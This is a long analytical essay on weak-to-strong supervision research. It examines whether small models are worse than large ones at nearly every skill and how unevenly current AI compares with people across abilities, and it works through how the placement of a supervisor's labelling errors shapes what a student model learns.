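The test is limited to flaws that somebody knew how to plant. A superhuman programmer might write other kinds of flaws, and the reviewer's score of 95 would not show whether it could find them. Sandwiching has a similar limit, since it needs experts who are still better than the model. Cotra expects that methods that have worked in several subjects and for people at several levels of ability will keep working when a model goes from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. That is reasonable for a small step, but it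 gives much less assurance about a model far beyond any expert.

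## Whether small models are worse at almost everything

The hopeful and worried views both compare people with a small model, on the assumption that the small model is worse than its student at every skill. Public test results make that assumption fairly easy to check, but the answer depends on whether one compares scores on whole benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), performance on a single task, or answers to individual questions.

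### One general factor

Suppose a table has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. If the models that score near the top on one benchmark usually score near the top on the others, a single number per model is enough to predict most of the table. This number is called the general factor. Factor analysis, which psychologists developed for human test scores, estimates how much of the variation in scores the general factor can explain. It also gives each benchmark a loading, the correlation between models' scores on that benchmark and the general factor. The square of the loading is the share of that benchmark's variation that the factor explains.

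In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks, including tests of science, programming, mathematics and following instructions. One factor explained 75% of the variation. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives the usual figure for human test scores as 40–60%. The factor explained the least variation on Humanity's Last Exam, which has very difficult academic questions (about 59%, from a loading of 0.77), and the most on GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions (about 89%, from a loading of 0.94). The rest is noise and skills particular to each benchmark.

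A figure for 156 models does not settle how any two of them compare, but a rough calculation helps. Assume that scores follow a bell curve and that the factor explains 75% of the variation on every benchmark. If two models are *d* standard deviations apart on the general factor, then

chance that the weaker model scores higher on a given benchmark = Φ(−d × √0.75 / √0.5) ≈ Φ(−1.22d)

Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x. The √0.75 is the contribution of the general factor, and the √0.5 comes from adding the unexplained quarter of the variation once for each model.

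| Distance between the models (standard deviations) | Chance that the weaker model is ahead on a given benchmark |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% |
| 1 | 11% |
| 2 | 0.7% |

The weaker of two models would outscore the stronger on about three benchmarks in ten if they were half a standard deviation apart, and almost never if they were far apart. The general factor is equally strong in both cases, so how often this happens in a weak-to-strong experiment depends on how far apart the researchers choose their two models to be.

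The factor is also a poor measure of the size of the gap on each benchmark, because factor analysis rescales every benchmark to have the same spread of scores, which removes the differences in percentage points. Two models might be two points apart on a test that nearly every model passes and thirty apart on a hard one. So a strong general factor supports the claim that a small model is worse at every skill, but not that it is worse by a similar margin on each.

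### Size and specialisation

A table of scores that includes both very weak and very strong models will almost automatically produce a large general factor. Similarly, in a school with pupils aged six to sixteen, the fastest runners also tend to know the most words, because speed and vocabulary both improve with age. The link would be much weaker among pupils of the same age.

The research organisation Epoch AI similarly warns that the correlations between benchmarks in its own data are inflated, because some benchmarks cover models released years apart, and those models rank the same way on almost any test. The median correlation between models' rankings on two benchmarks is 0.73. Under the bell-curve assumption, two benchmarks with that correlation would put a random pair of models in opposite orders about 23% of the time.

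Earlier factor analyses of language models' scores disagreed on the number of factors. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić and Gignac (2024) found one. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that such analyses leave out model size, which predicts performance so well that the factor they extract is largely a proxy for size. In Kearns's alternative, size influences several separate capabilities, which in turn influence the scores. This version fitted results from a public leaderboard of open models better than the usual factor model did, and the dominant factor disappeared.

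Kearns considers this a flaw in the usual method, since someone measuring mathematical ability does not want to measure parameter count instead. It is more of an advantage for weak-to-strong research, because researchers choose a supervisor and student that differ in size. If size drives the general factor, a large difference in size should put the student ahead nearly everywhere. The models in the original experiments also came from one family, so their particular strengths probably differed less than those of 156 models from many developers.

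Rankings of similarly sized models vary much more from test to test. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (Zan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 models with fewer than 10 billion parameters separately from larger ones, so that size would not decide the rankings. Two mathematics tests ranked these 52 models in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.86. But a test of common sense about social situations had correlations of only 0.2 and 0.06 with two other common-sense tests. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models with about 7 billion parameters each and found that different models led in mathematics, programming and logic. On 12% of the test questions, at most three of the 20 models were right.

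Developers may also be making their models more specialised. Krakauer applied principal component analysis, a method similar to factor analysis, to four benchmarks. The first component, which corresponds to the general factor, explained 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when developers began to release models trained to reason at length. The later group contains only four models, so the drop could be due to chance in which models were included.

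Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a similar analysis of a larger set of benchmarks. The first component explained about half the variation. Models scored high on a second component, of borderline significance, if they were good at agentic tasks (multi-step work on a computer) but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which fits Anthropic's public emphasis on agentic coding. If a developer's priorities can produce this kind of unevenness, researchers who want an uneven supervisor could probably train one, or start with one of the small specialists that Li and colleagues tested.

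### The supervisor's head start

The benchmark comparisons use models as their developers released them. In a weak-to-strong experiment, researchers first give the small model extra training on correct labels for the task. The student starts without this training, so the "weak" model may well be better at the task at that point.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) presents this as a puzzle. How can a student that scores 60% reach 75% by learning from a teacher that scores 70%, when copying the teacher perfectly would only bring it to 70%?

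Suppose a weak teacher answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and a stronger student answers 70. If the student knows everything the teacher knows, the two have 70 correct answers between them. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong on about 12 questions (30% of 40), so at least one is right on about 88. A student that learned from the teacher without forgetting what it already knew could then score above 70. Goel and colleagues call what the teacher knows and the student doesn't complementary knowledge. Burns and colleagues explained the student's improvement as elicitation, in which the teacher's labels bring out knowledge the student already had.

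To separate the two, Goel and colleagues paired four small models (1–3 billion parameters) with three larger ones (7–9 billion). They trained all 12 pairs on 15 of the original language tasks, using the confidence loss. The averages over these 180 runs were:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor, trained on correct labels | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
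| Strong ceiling | 86.3% |
| Questions that the supervisor or the ceiling model got right | 89.2% |

The small supervisor scored 4.1 points above the untrained student but 7.1 points below the strong ceiling, which was the larger model given the same training. The supervisor's lead therefore came from its extra training. The student recovered 3.3 points of the 7.1-point gap, a PGR of 0.46.

The last row of the table shows how far the small model's correct answers overlapped with the larger model's. The supervisor was right and the ceiling model wrong on about 2.9% of all questions, and the reverse was true on 10.0%. If the two models' errors had been unrelated, the first figure would have been nearly 11%. But the supervisor also failed on about four-fifths of the questions that the ceiling model got wrong. Even within a task, then, the small model could add little to what the larger model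 could do when trained on correct labels.

Goel and colleagues then checked what the trained student had learned. The student was right on 71.9% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right, so it often didn't copy the supervisor's mistakes. It was also right on 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, which they attribute to complementary knowledge. Some of that may be luck, because two training runs of the same model can differ on borderline questions. They conclude that the strong ceiling underestimates what a student could achieve by fully using its supervisor's knowledge. The difference is 2.9 points with a small-model supervisor, but it could be much larger with a supervisor that was better than the student at entire skills.

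### Similar errors and smaller gains

Goel and colleagues also asked whether students gain more from supervisors that are less like them. Raw agreement is a poor measure of likeness, because two accurate models agree often simply by both being right. They therefore started from an existing measure that subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

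In the simplest sense, two models agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. The supervisor and the ceiling model in the table above agree on about 87% of questions. Two models with these accuracies but unrelated errors would agree on 71%. Their similarity is therefore roughly (0.87 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or 0.55, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. Goel and colleagues' version, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), instead uses the probability that each model gives to each answer, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

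Goel and colleagues measured the similarity (CAPA) between each supervisor and its student before the student's training. The less alike the two were, the more the student gained (a correlation of −0.85). But a supervisor that is much more accurate than the untrained student also tends to be less like it, and the student has more to learn from it. With the accuracy gap held constant, the correlation shrank to −0.35, which is still statistically significant but means that dissimilarity accounts for about 12% of the remaining variation in gains. Goel and colleagues add that they have not established cause and effect, since nobody has a good way to make a model less similar without also making it less capable. A theoretical paper, *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), also derives larger gains when teacher and student are less alike.

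This gives the hopeful view some support, since human errors may differ from a large model's errors more than a small model's errors do. But the supervisors in these experiments were ordinary small models whose average accuracy was well above chance, so the result may not extend to a supervisor that is right only 40% of the time on some skill.

Differences between models may also be shrinking. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the correction for chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern on other data. When two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, especially if both are accurate overall. Neither comparison shows directly that small and large models are converging.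 But if they are, a large model will have less to learn from a small one, and the small model will be a poorer stand-in for any human who makes different kinds of mistakes.

### How often the weaker model is right

A weaker model can beat a stronger one on some questions without being better at any skill. If two models score 70% and 90% on every topic and their errors are independent, the weaker model would be right and the stronger one wrong on 7% of questions (70% of 10%). One answer per question from each model is not enough to tell whether the weaker model won through luck or real knowledge.

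Chen (2026), in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, had three models answer each of 500 mathematics problems 30 times to reduce the role of luck. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters averaged 76%, and a reasoning model with 49 billion averaged 96%. The Llama model had the higher success rate on 20 problems (4%) and the reasoning model on 231, with ties on the rest. The third model, a reasoning model with only 9 billion parameters, also averaged 96%. Of the two reasoning models, one did better on 41 problems and the other on 46. The weakest of the three models was also the largest, so size is an unreliable guide to strength when models come from different generations or had different training.

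In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) looked for whole topics on which smaller models do better. They tested 19 models from four families on questions about images, and compared smaller and larger members of the same family on each benchmark's own categories. They counted a category for the smaller model if it had at least 20 questions and the smaller model was at least five ahead. This happened in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. Between the smallest and largest models in the three families with more than two sizes, it happened in 9 of 666, or 1.4%.

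A few of the exceptions were large. On 71 questions about basic economic principles, a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters beat its 27-billion-parameter relative by 39 points. Others depend on how one measures size. In several of the biggest exceptions, the larger model was a mixture of experts, which uses only a fraction of its parameters at a time. When Saxena and colleagues asked both models to reason step by step, only 96 of the 375 exceptions remained, partly because the smaller models often got worse. Some of the 375 were probably chance results, since the researchers picked them out of thousands of comparisons.

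Sometimes a larger model does worse than a smaller one because of how it answers. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, gave 1,485 text problems to 31 models. On 115 of them (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters were on average more accurate than those with 70 billion or more. Hakim suspected that the large models' long answers were leading them into mistakes, and retested seven models on these problems with instructions to answer briefly. The large models improved by 26 points, and the small models' lead fell from 44 points to 15. On the mathematics and science problems, the large models moved ahead.

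Part of that recovery may be regression to the mean, because Hakim selected the problems on which large models did unusually badly. Even so, this kind of failure should matter less in weak-to-strong experiments on two-choice questions, where the models learn to give a label rather than a long answer. They therefore have less opportunity to switch from a correct answer to a wrong one as they write.

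### Inverse scaling

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest whose results appeared in 2023, identified 11 tasks that showed inverse scaling, meaning that larger models did worse on them than smaller ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains one of them, hindsight neglect, in which a model judges whether a bet was worth taking. The prompt first shows several examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. The model then has to judge a bet whose result doesn't match its quality, such as one where someone pays $10 for a one-in-ten chance of $20 and wins. That bet was bad because the chance was worth only $2 on average. A model that has learned from the examples that winning bets are good ones will get this wrong, and larger models did so more often.

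These tasks were rare even then, and the contest had asked people to look for them. By Hakim's account, the much broader BIG-Bench collection showed inverse scaling on 12 of its 204 tasks. When Wei and colleagues tested a wider range of model sizes in 2023, performance on many of the tasks fell at middle sizes but recovered in the largest models. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports tests of nine of the contest's tasks on Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini. The tests varied how long the models reasoned rather than how large they were, and performance mostly stayed level or improved with more reasoning. The original tasks are therefore weak evidence against a uniform gap today, and the image categories that Saxena and colleagues found are better evidence.

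### Where the description holds

A small model can fairly be described as worse at almost everything than a much more capable one. The exceptions are a few per cent of topics or problems, and they become rarer as the capability gap widens. This supports the criticism that weak-to-strong experiments leave out supervisors that have a real advantage over the strong model in some areas.

The description of small models as worse at almost everything fits some weak-to-strong experiments better than others. Burns and colleagues varied the gap between supervisor and student. In their closest pairs, the supervisor may have been better than the student on some topics, while in their widest pairs it was almost certainly worse across the board. If a method works on close pairs and fails on distant ones, the reason may be partly that the gap is more even across topics, and not only that it is larger.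 Researchers could check how even the gap is by counting, for each topic, the questions that the supervisor gets right and the ceiling model gets wrong.

The claim that the gap is about the same size on every skill has much less support, so the example of a supervisor that trails by exactly 20 points on each skill is a simplification. Real small models probably fall further behind on some skills than on others, but the gap seldom varies sharply from skill to skill.

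## How uneven the gap between humans and AI is

A small model rarely beats a much larger one on a whole topic, but people are still better than the best AI models at some broad skills and much worse at others. Two groups of researchers have proposed ways to measure this unevenness across the range of human abilities. Only one has published scores for real models, and those are more than a year old. More recent tests cover fewer skills.

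### Ten human abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of factor analyses of human test scores. They chose ten broad abilities, divided each into narrower ones, and adapted tests designed for people to check which of them a model has. Each broad ability contributes up to 10 points to a total of 100. As percentages of the maximum for each ability, the October 2025 scores were:

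| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| Reasoning about unfamiliar problems | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 60% |
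| Speed | 30% | 30% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The scores also improved unevenly between the two models. Reasoning rose by 70 points and mathematics by 60, while memory storage, recall and speed did not improve.

The scores show where people are ahead, but they don't measure how far AI is ahead because they stop at the level of a well-educated adult. A model that just matches such a person in mathematics gets 100%, and so does one that outperforms professional mathematicians. Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge. The website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only these two models in August 2026, so the most complete set of scores is for a model that developers have since surpassed several times.

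The total is an average, which lets strong abilities make up for missing ones. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculates it with a formula that can give low scores more weight:

score = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten ability scores. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, the lowest scores count for more. Fourati averages the results for p between −1 and 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (a point above the published total) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

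Much of the drop for GPT-5 comes from its score of zero for memory storage. A zero on any ability would make the whole score zero whenever p is 0 or below, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number, and the result depends partly on the number he chose. The stricter score suits a job that requires all ten abilities but is too harsh for one that needs only a few.

### Comparing AI with a sample of people

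Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, describe Google DeepMind's framework, which compares AI with real people instead of a fixed standard. The paper is dated March 2026 and appeared online in May. It lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of speech and other output, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, executive functions such as planning, and metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. The comparison has three steps:

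1. Test the AI on a broad set of private tasks for each faculty.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, calculate the percentage of people whom the AI outperforms.

Ranking an AI against a representative sample of people would show where it is ahead as well as where it is behind. An AI might outperform 99% of people at reasoning but only 20% at social cognition. However, an AI that outperforms everyone in the sample gets the same result whether its lead is small or large. A representative sample also contains few specialists, whereas a developer could hire a doctor to supervise medical advice.

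DeepMind has not yet published such a profile for a real system. The paper's examples are hypothetical, and Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

A related DeepMind paper offers a single number for unevenness. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, first express the AI's score on each task in human standard deviations:

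z = (AI's score − human average) / human standard deviation

They cap z at a limit such as 3 in either direction so that one extreme result cannot dominate. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of z across tasks. It is 0 when the gap is uniform, meaning the AI is better or worse than people by the same amount on every task.

The worked example uses only two tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 above on mathematics and 0.47 above on the puzzles, for an index of 0.91.

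The gap was still uneven after the index fell from 1.50 to 0.91, but it was no longer jagged in the sense used in weak-to-strong research. This change is more important than the drop, which does not reveal it. The average person was ahead of the older model on the puzzles, while the newer model was ahead on both tests by different amounts. The cap also affects the trend, because the index is 0 once an AI is at least three standard deviations ahead on every task, even if its lead is far larger on some tasks than on others.

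### The evidence from late 2026

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which Anthropic published the same month, describes how the company's new model put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours.

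The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects on which people judge an AI's work to be at least as good as a professional's. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, up from 2.5% for the best agent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. That is a large improvement, but Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional standard on most of the projects, even though it excels at advanced mathematics.

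Vision is the best-documented AI weakness. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, October 2026) tested 25 models on 522 questions about what a picture or video implies, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. Twenty people scored 93.1%, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. People led by 34 to 43 points in each of the four subject areas, so their lead on this test was fairly even.

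Guo and colleagues kept only the questions on which every reviewer agreed about the answer, which helped the human score. But this doesn't explain why the models scored low on questions that people find obvious. Guo and colleagues attributed 53% of the models' failures to misreading what was visible, 41% to misjudging something the scene only implied, and just 5% to faulty logic.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in November on easier questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions, in groups of four closely related versions. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all four versions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

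Kelly and colleagues wrote these questions by starting from ones that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once, so the exam exaggerates how often AI fails at simple things. A person who answered hundreds of easy questions several times would also slip occasionally, so not all of the missing 14% is a gap between AI and people.

The leading models also have different strengths. *HumanSightBench* (2026) ranks eight of them on 21 visual abilities, with GPT-6 Astra first outright in 11 and Qwen 3.8 Max in five. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra was ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics and behind it in software engineering. A supervisor may therefore be better at a given skill than one model and worse than another.

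Older comparisons fill in some of the remaining skills. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, reviewed the evidence in July 2026. The first, second and last rows of this table come from their review:

| Task | Date of AI result | People | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing very difficult medical cases | 2025 | 20% | 80–85.5% |
| Graduate-level science questions | December 2024 | 65% | 87.7% |
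| Inferring what pictures and videos imply | October 2026 | 93.1% | 53.6% |
| Freelance projects | November 2026 | a professional's work is the standard | 41.3% as good or better |
| Household tasks, done by robots | 2026 | routine for most people | 12% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the doctors were generalists who had to work without search engines or colleagues, while the people who answered the science questions were experts in the subject. Even so, no single number could describe the gap, which ranges from about 60 points in AI's favor to nearly 90 in people's favor.

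Whether humans or AI agents score higher can also depend on the time allowed. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison from a 2025 report in which the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts on AI research tasks when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours.

Ethan Mollick, a business professor who tested Fable 5.2 before its release, thinks the remaining gaps are harder to describe than they used to be. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he writes that they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. He asked the model to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major errors in the result, but the first version was accurate and dull, and the second was a childish game.

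This is one user's experience, and Mollick admits he cannot always tell a lack of taste from an unclear request. His description fits written work better than vision, where Kelly and colleagues still found many simple errors.

### Whether the unevenness will last

The main reason to expect lasting unevenness is that developers can train AI more effectively on work they can check. A program either passes its tests or fails them, so a model can practise on millions of problems and learn from each result. Nobody can score a business strategy in the same way, because its success may not be clear for years. Toner gives this explanation along with three others:

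- **Context.** A programmer can give a model all the code for a project. But a university finance officer relies on knowing which guidance is out of date and whom to ask for an exception, and little of this is written down.
- **Adversaries.** An AI that helps a scientist works among people who want it to succeed. One that deals with the public or an enemy army faces people who are trying to trick it.
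- **Physical work.** Even jobs that look purely mental may depend on experience with equipment or on meeting people in person.

Two later commentaries both distinguish tasks with verifiable answers from open-ended ones. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, expected that model to do best in verifiable areas and to have many problems with open-ended work.

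Poor generalization may be a deeper cause of this unevenness. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who believes that models generalize far worse than people. The essay argues that a person's skill at one task often predicts their skill at similar tasks, but that this does not hold for AI. This can be true even though models' benchmark scores show a strong general factor. That factor concerns which models do better than others, while the essay is about which tasks a given model can do, so all models could improve together and still fail at things people find easy.

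Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, shows how unevenness could persist as AI improves overall. He compares what an AI knows to the pillars of a bridge, where the AI has to guess its way across the gaps. If the gaps alternate between 2 and 8 metres, the average gap is 5 metres, but the long gaps make up 80% of the distance a person crosses. If the developer doubles the number of pillars and the gaps shrink to 1 and 4 metres, every crossing is safer, but the long gaps still make up 80% of the distance.

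The result depends on where the new pillars go. Gans assumes that progress shrinks every gap in proportion, but a developer who knew where the long gaps were could add pillars there first. Developers often do something like this once a benchmark exposes a weakness.

One example is the ARC-AGI tests, which François Chollet designed around puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge but that were hard for AI. When the second version appeared in 2025, leading models scored under 5%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score in the annual contest then rose from about 24% to 91.25% in a year.

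The third version, a set of games with no instructions, lasted only about six months. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when a different setup preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. On 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median person. Some apparent weaknesses may therefore come from the software around a model and disappear when that software changes.

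Coey gives a more general reason to expect the gaps to close. People are probably good at science, including the taste and judgment it requires, because evolution favoured those abilities. But evolution also favoured recognising faces, using language and understanding other minds, and AI has been catching up with people on all of these. Coey sees no reason scientific judgment should be different.

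Guo and colleagues' results suggest that AI has further to go than this implies. Social understanding was the weakest area for 21 of their 25 models, and the best model scored 46.1% on it, compared with 89.1% for people. But scores on the whole test are rising quickly. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.5%, and its successor, Opus 5.5, scored 44.6%.

Fast progress on ARC-AGI is consistent with Toner's explanation, which predicts that AI will improve on tests with clear scores. Open-ended work is a better test of the disagreement. Scores on the Remote Labor Index, whose projects people have to judge, rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. This is strong evidence that AI is also improving at open-ended work, though its skills could still become more uneven if it improves faster at checkable work.

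Whether people stay ahead of AI at anything matters more for weak-to-strong research than whether the gap becomes equally wide across tasks. The past two years suggest that people will soon lose their lead on many of the tasks where they still have one. They are most likely to keep it in physical work and in jobs that depend on unwritten knowledge.

### Doing a task and judging the result

Most of these tests measure whether a person or a model can do a task, but a supervisor has to judge the result, which can be much easier. No mathematician had proved the Riemann hypothesis, but the new proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so people only have to check that it proves the right statement. AI's lead in mathematics is therefore no obstacle to supervising this kind of work.

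The same may be true to a lesser degree in medicine. The doctors in the 2025 comparison correctly diagnosed only 20% of the difficult cases. That figure does not measure how often they would choose correctly between two diagnoses if an AI gave its reasons for each, which is closer to what a supervisor does.

Mollick was better than the AI at judging the literature course it made for him, though not at making one. He thought similar work would have taken people months, but he saw at once that the first version was boring. The AI fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but had not found any of them itself.

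In another of Mollick's tests, the hard part was judging the model's work. He asked it to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year with almost no work from him. It planned a newsletter about upcoming local government projects for people who sell equipment, and estimated a 20% to 40% chance of success. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, found the plan plausible, but he would have had to run the business to find out whether it would succeed.

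An AI's ability to do a task can also differ from its ability to judge whether it was done well. Guo and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to grade the other models' answers, although it could solve only 30.5% of the questions itself. It could do this because people had written a correct answer and a list of requirements for every question, but a supervisor of superhuman AI would not have these.

A weakness at doing a task can carry over to judging it. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on visual puzzles like those websites use to keep out bots. On some of the puzzles, the models could see the effects of their actions, but they often misread those effects too, so they did not realise they had made mistakes.

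A capability profile for weak-to-strong research should therefore list how accurately the supervisor judges each kind of work. Reward modelling already measures this, because the task is to judge replies. The profiles from Hendrycks and colleagues are not a substitute, because readers could wrongly conclude from them that people are poor supervisors in mathematics, where a computer can check the proof, or good supervisors in areas where nobody can reliably tell a good result from a bad one.

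People's skill at judging may also change. Margondai and colleagues expect human work to shift from producing things to checking them, but people usually learn to judge work by doing it. In one study they discuss, experienced doctors began using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies, and their detection rate in procedures without AI then fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study covered only 19 doctors, and differences between the patients before and after the change could explain the drop. If the effect is real, relying on AI for a task could gradually weaken the skills people need to supervise it.

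## How the location of errors changes what the student learns

The small model and the human in the four-skill example are equally accurate overall, but their wrong labels fall in different places. A short calculation shows roughly how different their students could be.

### A student that follows the majority

An idealized student might already know the right answer to 90% of the questions in each skill and be able to tell which skill a question tests. It does not know what the developer wants, so it has to learn from training whether to give the answers it believes. It keeps giving those answers in skills where most of the supervisor's labels match them, and learns to give the opposite answers in skills where most of the labels contradict them.

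Assume also that the supervisor's errors fall at random within each skill. Each question has only two choices, so a label matches the student's answer when both are right or both are wrong:

share of matching labels = 0.9 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p)

Here p is the supervisor's accuracy on the skill. For the small model p is 0.7 everywhere, so 66% of its labels match. The student keeps its own answers and scores 90% on every skill. The human's labels lead to a different result:

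| Skill | Human's accuracy | Labels that match the student's answers | Student's score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 86% | 90% |
| B | 95% | 86% | 90% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| D | 40% | 42% | 10% |
| Average | 70% | 66% | 60% |

On D, most labels contradict the student's answers, so it reverses them. Because those answers were 90% right, its accuracy falls to 10%. On C, the labels match and contradict the student's answers equally often. In a single run, the student would move towards 90% or 10% accuracy by chance, and the 50% in the table is the average of the two.

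The small model's student therefore finishes 20 points above its supervisor (a PGR of 1), while the human's student finishes 10 points below (a PGR of −0.5). The human's student would have scored higher (67.5%) by copying the human's answers on C and D. It does worse because it turns labels that are wrong slightly more than half the time into a rule that is wrong nearly all the time.

The result depends on the student's ability to tell the skills apart. Without it, the student would pool all 4,000 labels, 66% of which match its own answers, and would score 90% on every skill with either supervisor. Large language models can usually recognise the subject of a question, so they have the ability that causes the harm here, although they may also carry habits from one subject to another.

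### How real students differ

The idealized student's score changes too abruptly. If the human's accuracy on D rose from 49% to 51%, the student's score would jump from 10% to 90%, whereas a real student's would change gradually. A real student may also learn false answers less readily, because pretraining has made it more likely to give true ones.

The assumption of random errors is least plausible on D, where the human is probably following a misleading cue. The student could learn that cue instead of reversing everything it knows, and would then score about 40%, like the human. So the 10% figure is better read as an illustration of the danger than as a forecast.

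Real students also lose some accuracy when the correct label is still the most common one. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured this on Laya, a small language model that chooses between named options, such as which department should handle a customer's message. They trained it on 2,818 examples after replacing some of the correct labels with wrong ones, then tested it on new examples with correct labels:

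| Wrong labels in training | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|
| None | 86.9% |
| 10%, at random | 86.7% |
| 20%, at random | 83.5% |
| 40%, at random | 78.1% |
| 20%, always the most confusable option | 79.4% |

The idealized student would have lost no accuracy in any of these rows. Laya lost 8.7 points when 40% of the labels were wrong, but it was still about 17 points more accurate than the labels it learned from. A simple classifier that only counts words and word fragments lost 19.5 points on the same labels, so pretraining probably made Laya less sensitive to the errors.

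The last row of the table has as many errors as the 20% random row, but each wrong label is the option that models trained on correct labels were most likely to confuse with the right one. For example, questions about logging in are labeled as questions about passwords. These errors lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, more than twice as much as random errors did, and left Laya no more accurate than its labels. The evidence is thin because each result with wrong labels comes from a single training run. Khan and Misri also used the test examples to find the confusable options, which may have exaggerated the difference.

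A two-choice question has only one wrong answer, so errors cannot concentrate on one of several wrong options. They can differ only in which questions they affect.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

Burns and colleagues tested this directly in an appendix. For each language dataset they took the correct labels and flipped just enough of them to match the accuracy of a particular small model. They chose which labels to flip in five ways:

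- at random
- on the longest questions
- on the shortest questions
- on the questions where the strong ceiling model was least confident
- on the questions that the strong ceiling model answered correctly with the most confidence

They then trained students on each set, and on the small model's own labels for comparison. Every set had the same accuracy, but the results varied widely. Students trained on random flips often kept improving throughout training, while those trained on the small model's labels often improved at first and then began to learn its errors. When the errors were on the longest questions, students began to learn them much sooner.

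Length is easy for a student to detect, which may explain that last result. Suppose that only the labels for the longest 30% of the questions are wrong. The labels would match the idealized student's answers on short questions and contradict them on long ones. The student would then score 90% on the short questions and 10% on the long ones, or 66% overall. If the same number of errors were scattered at random, it would score 90%.

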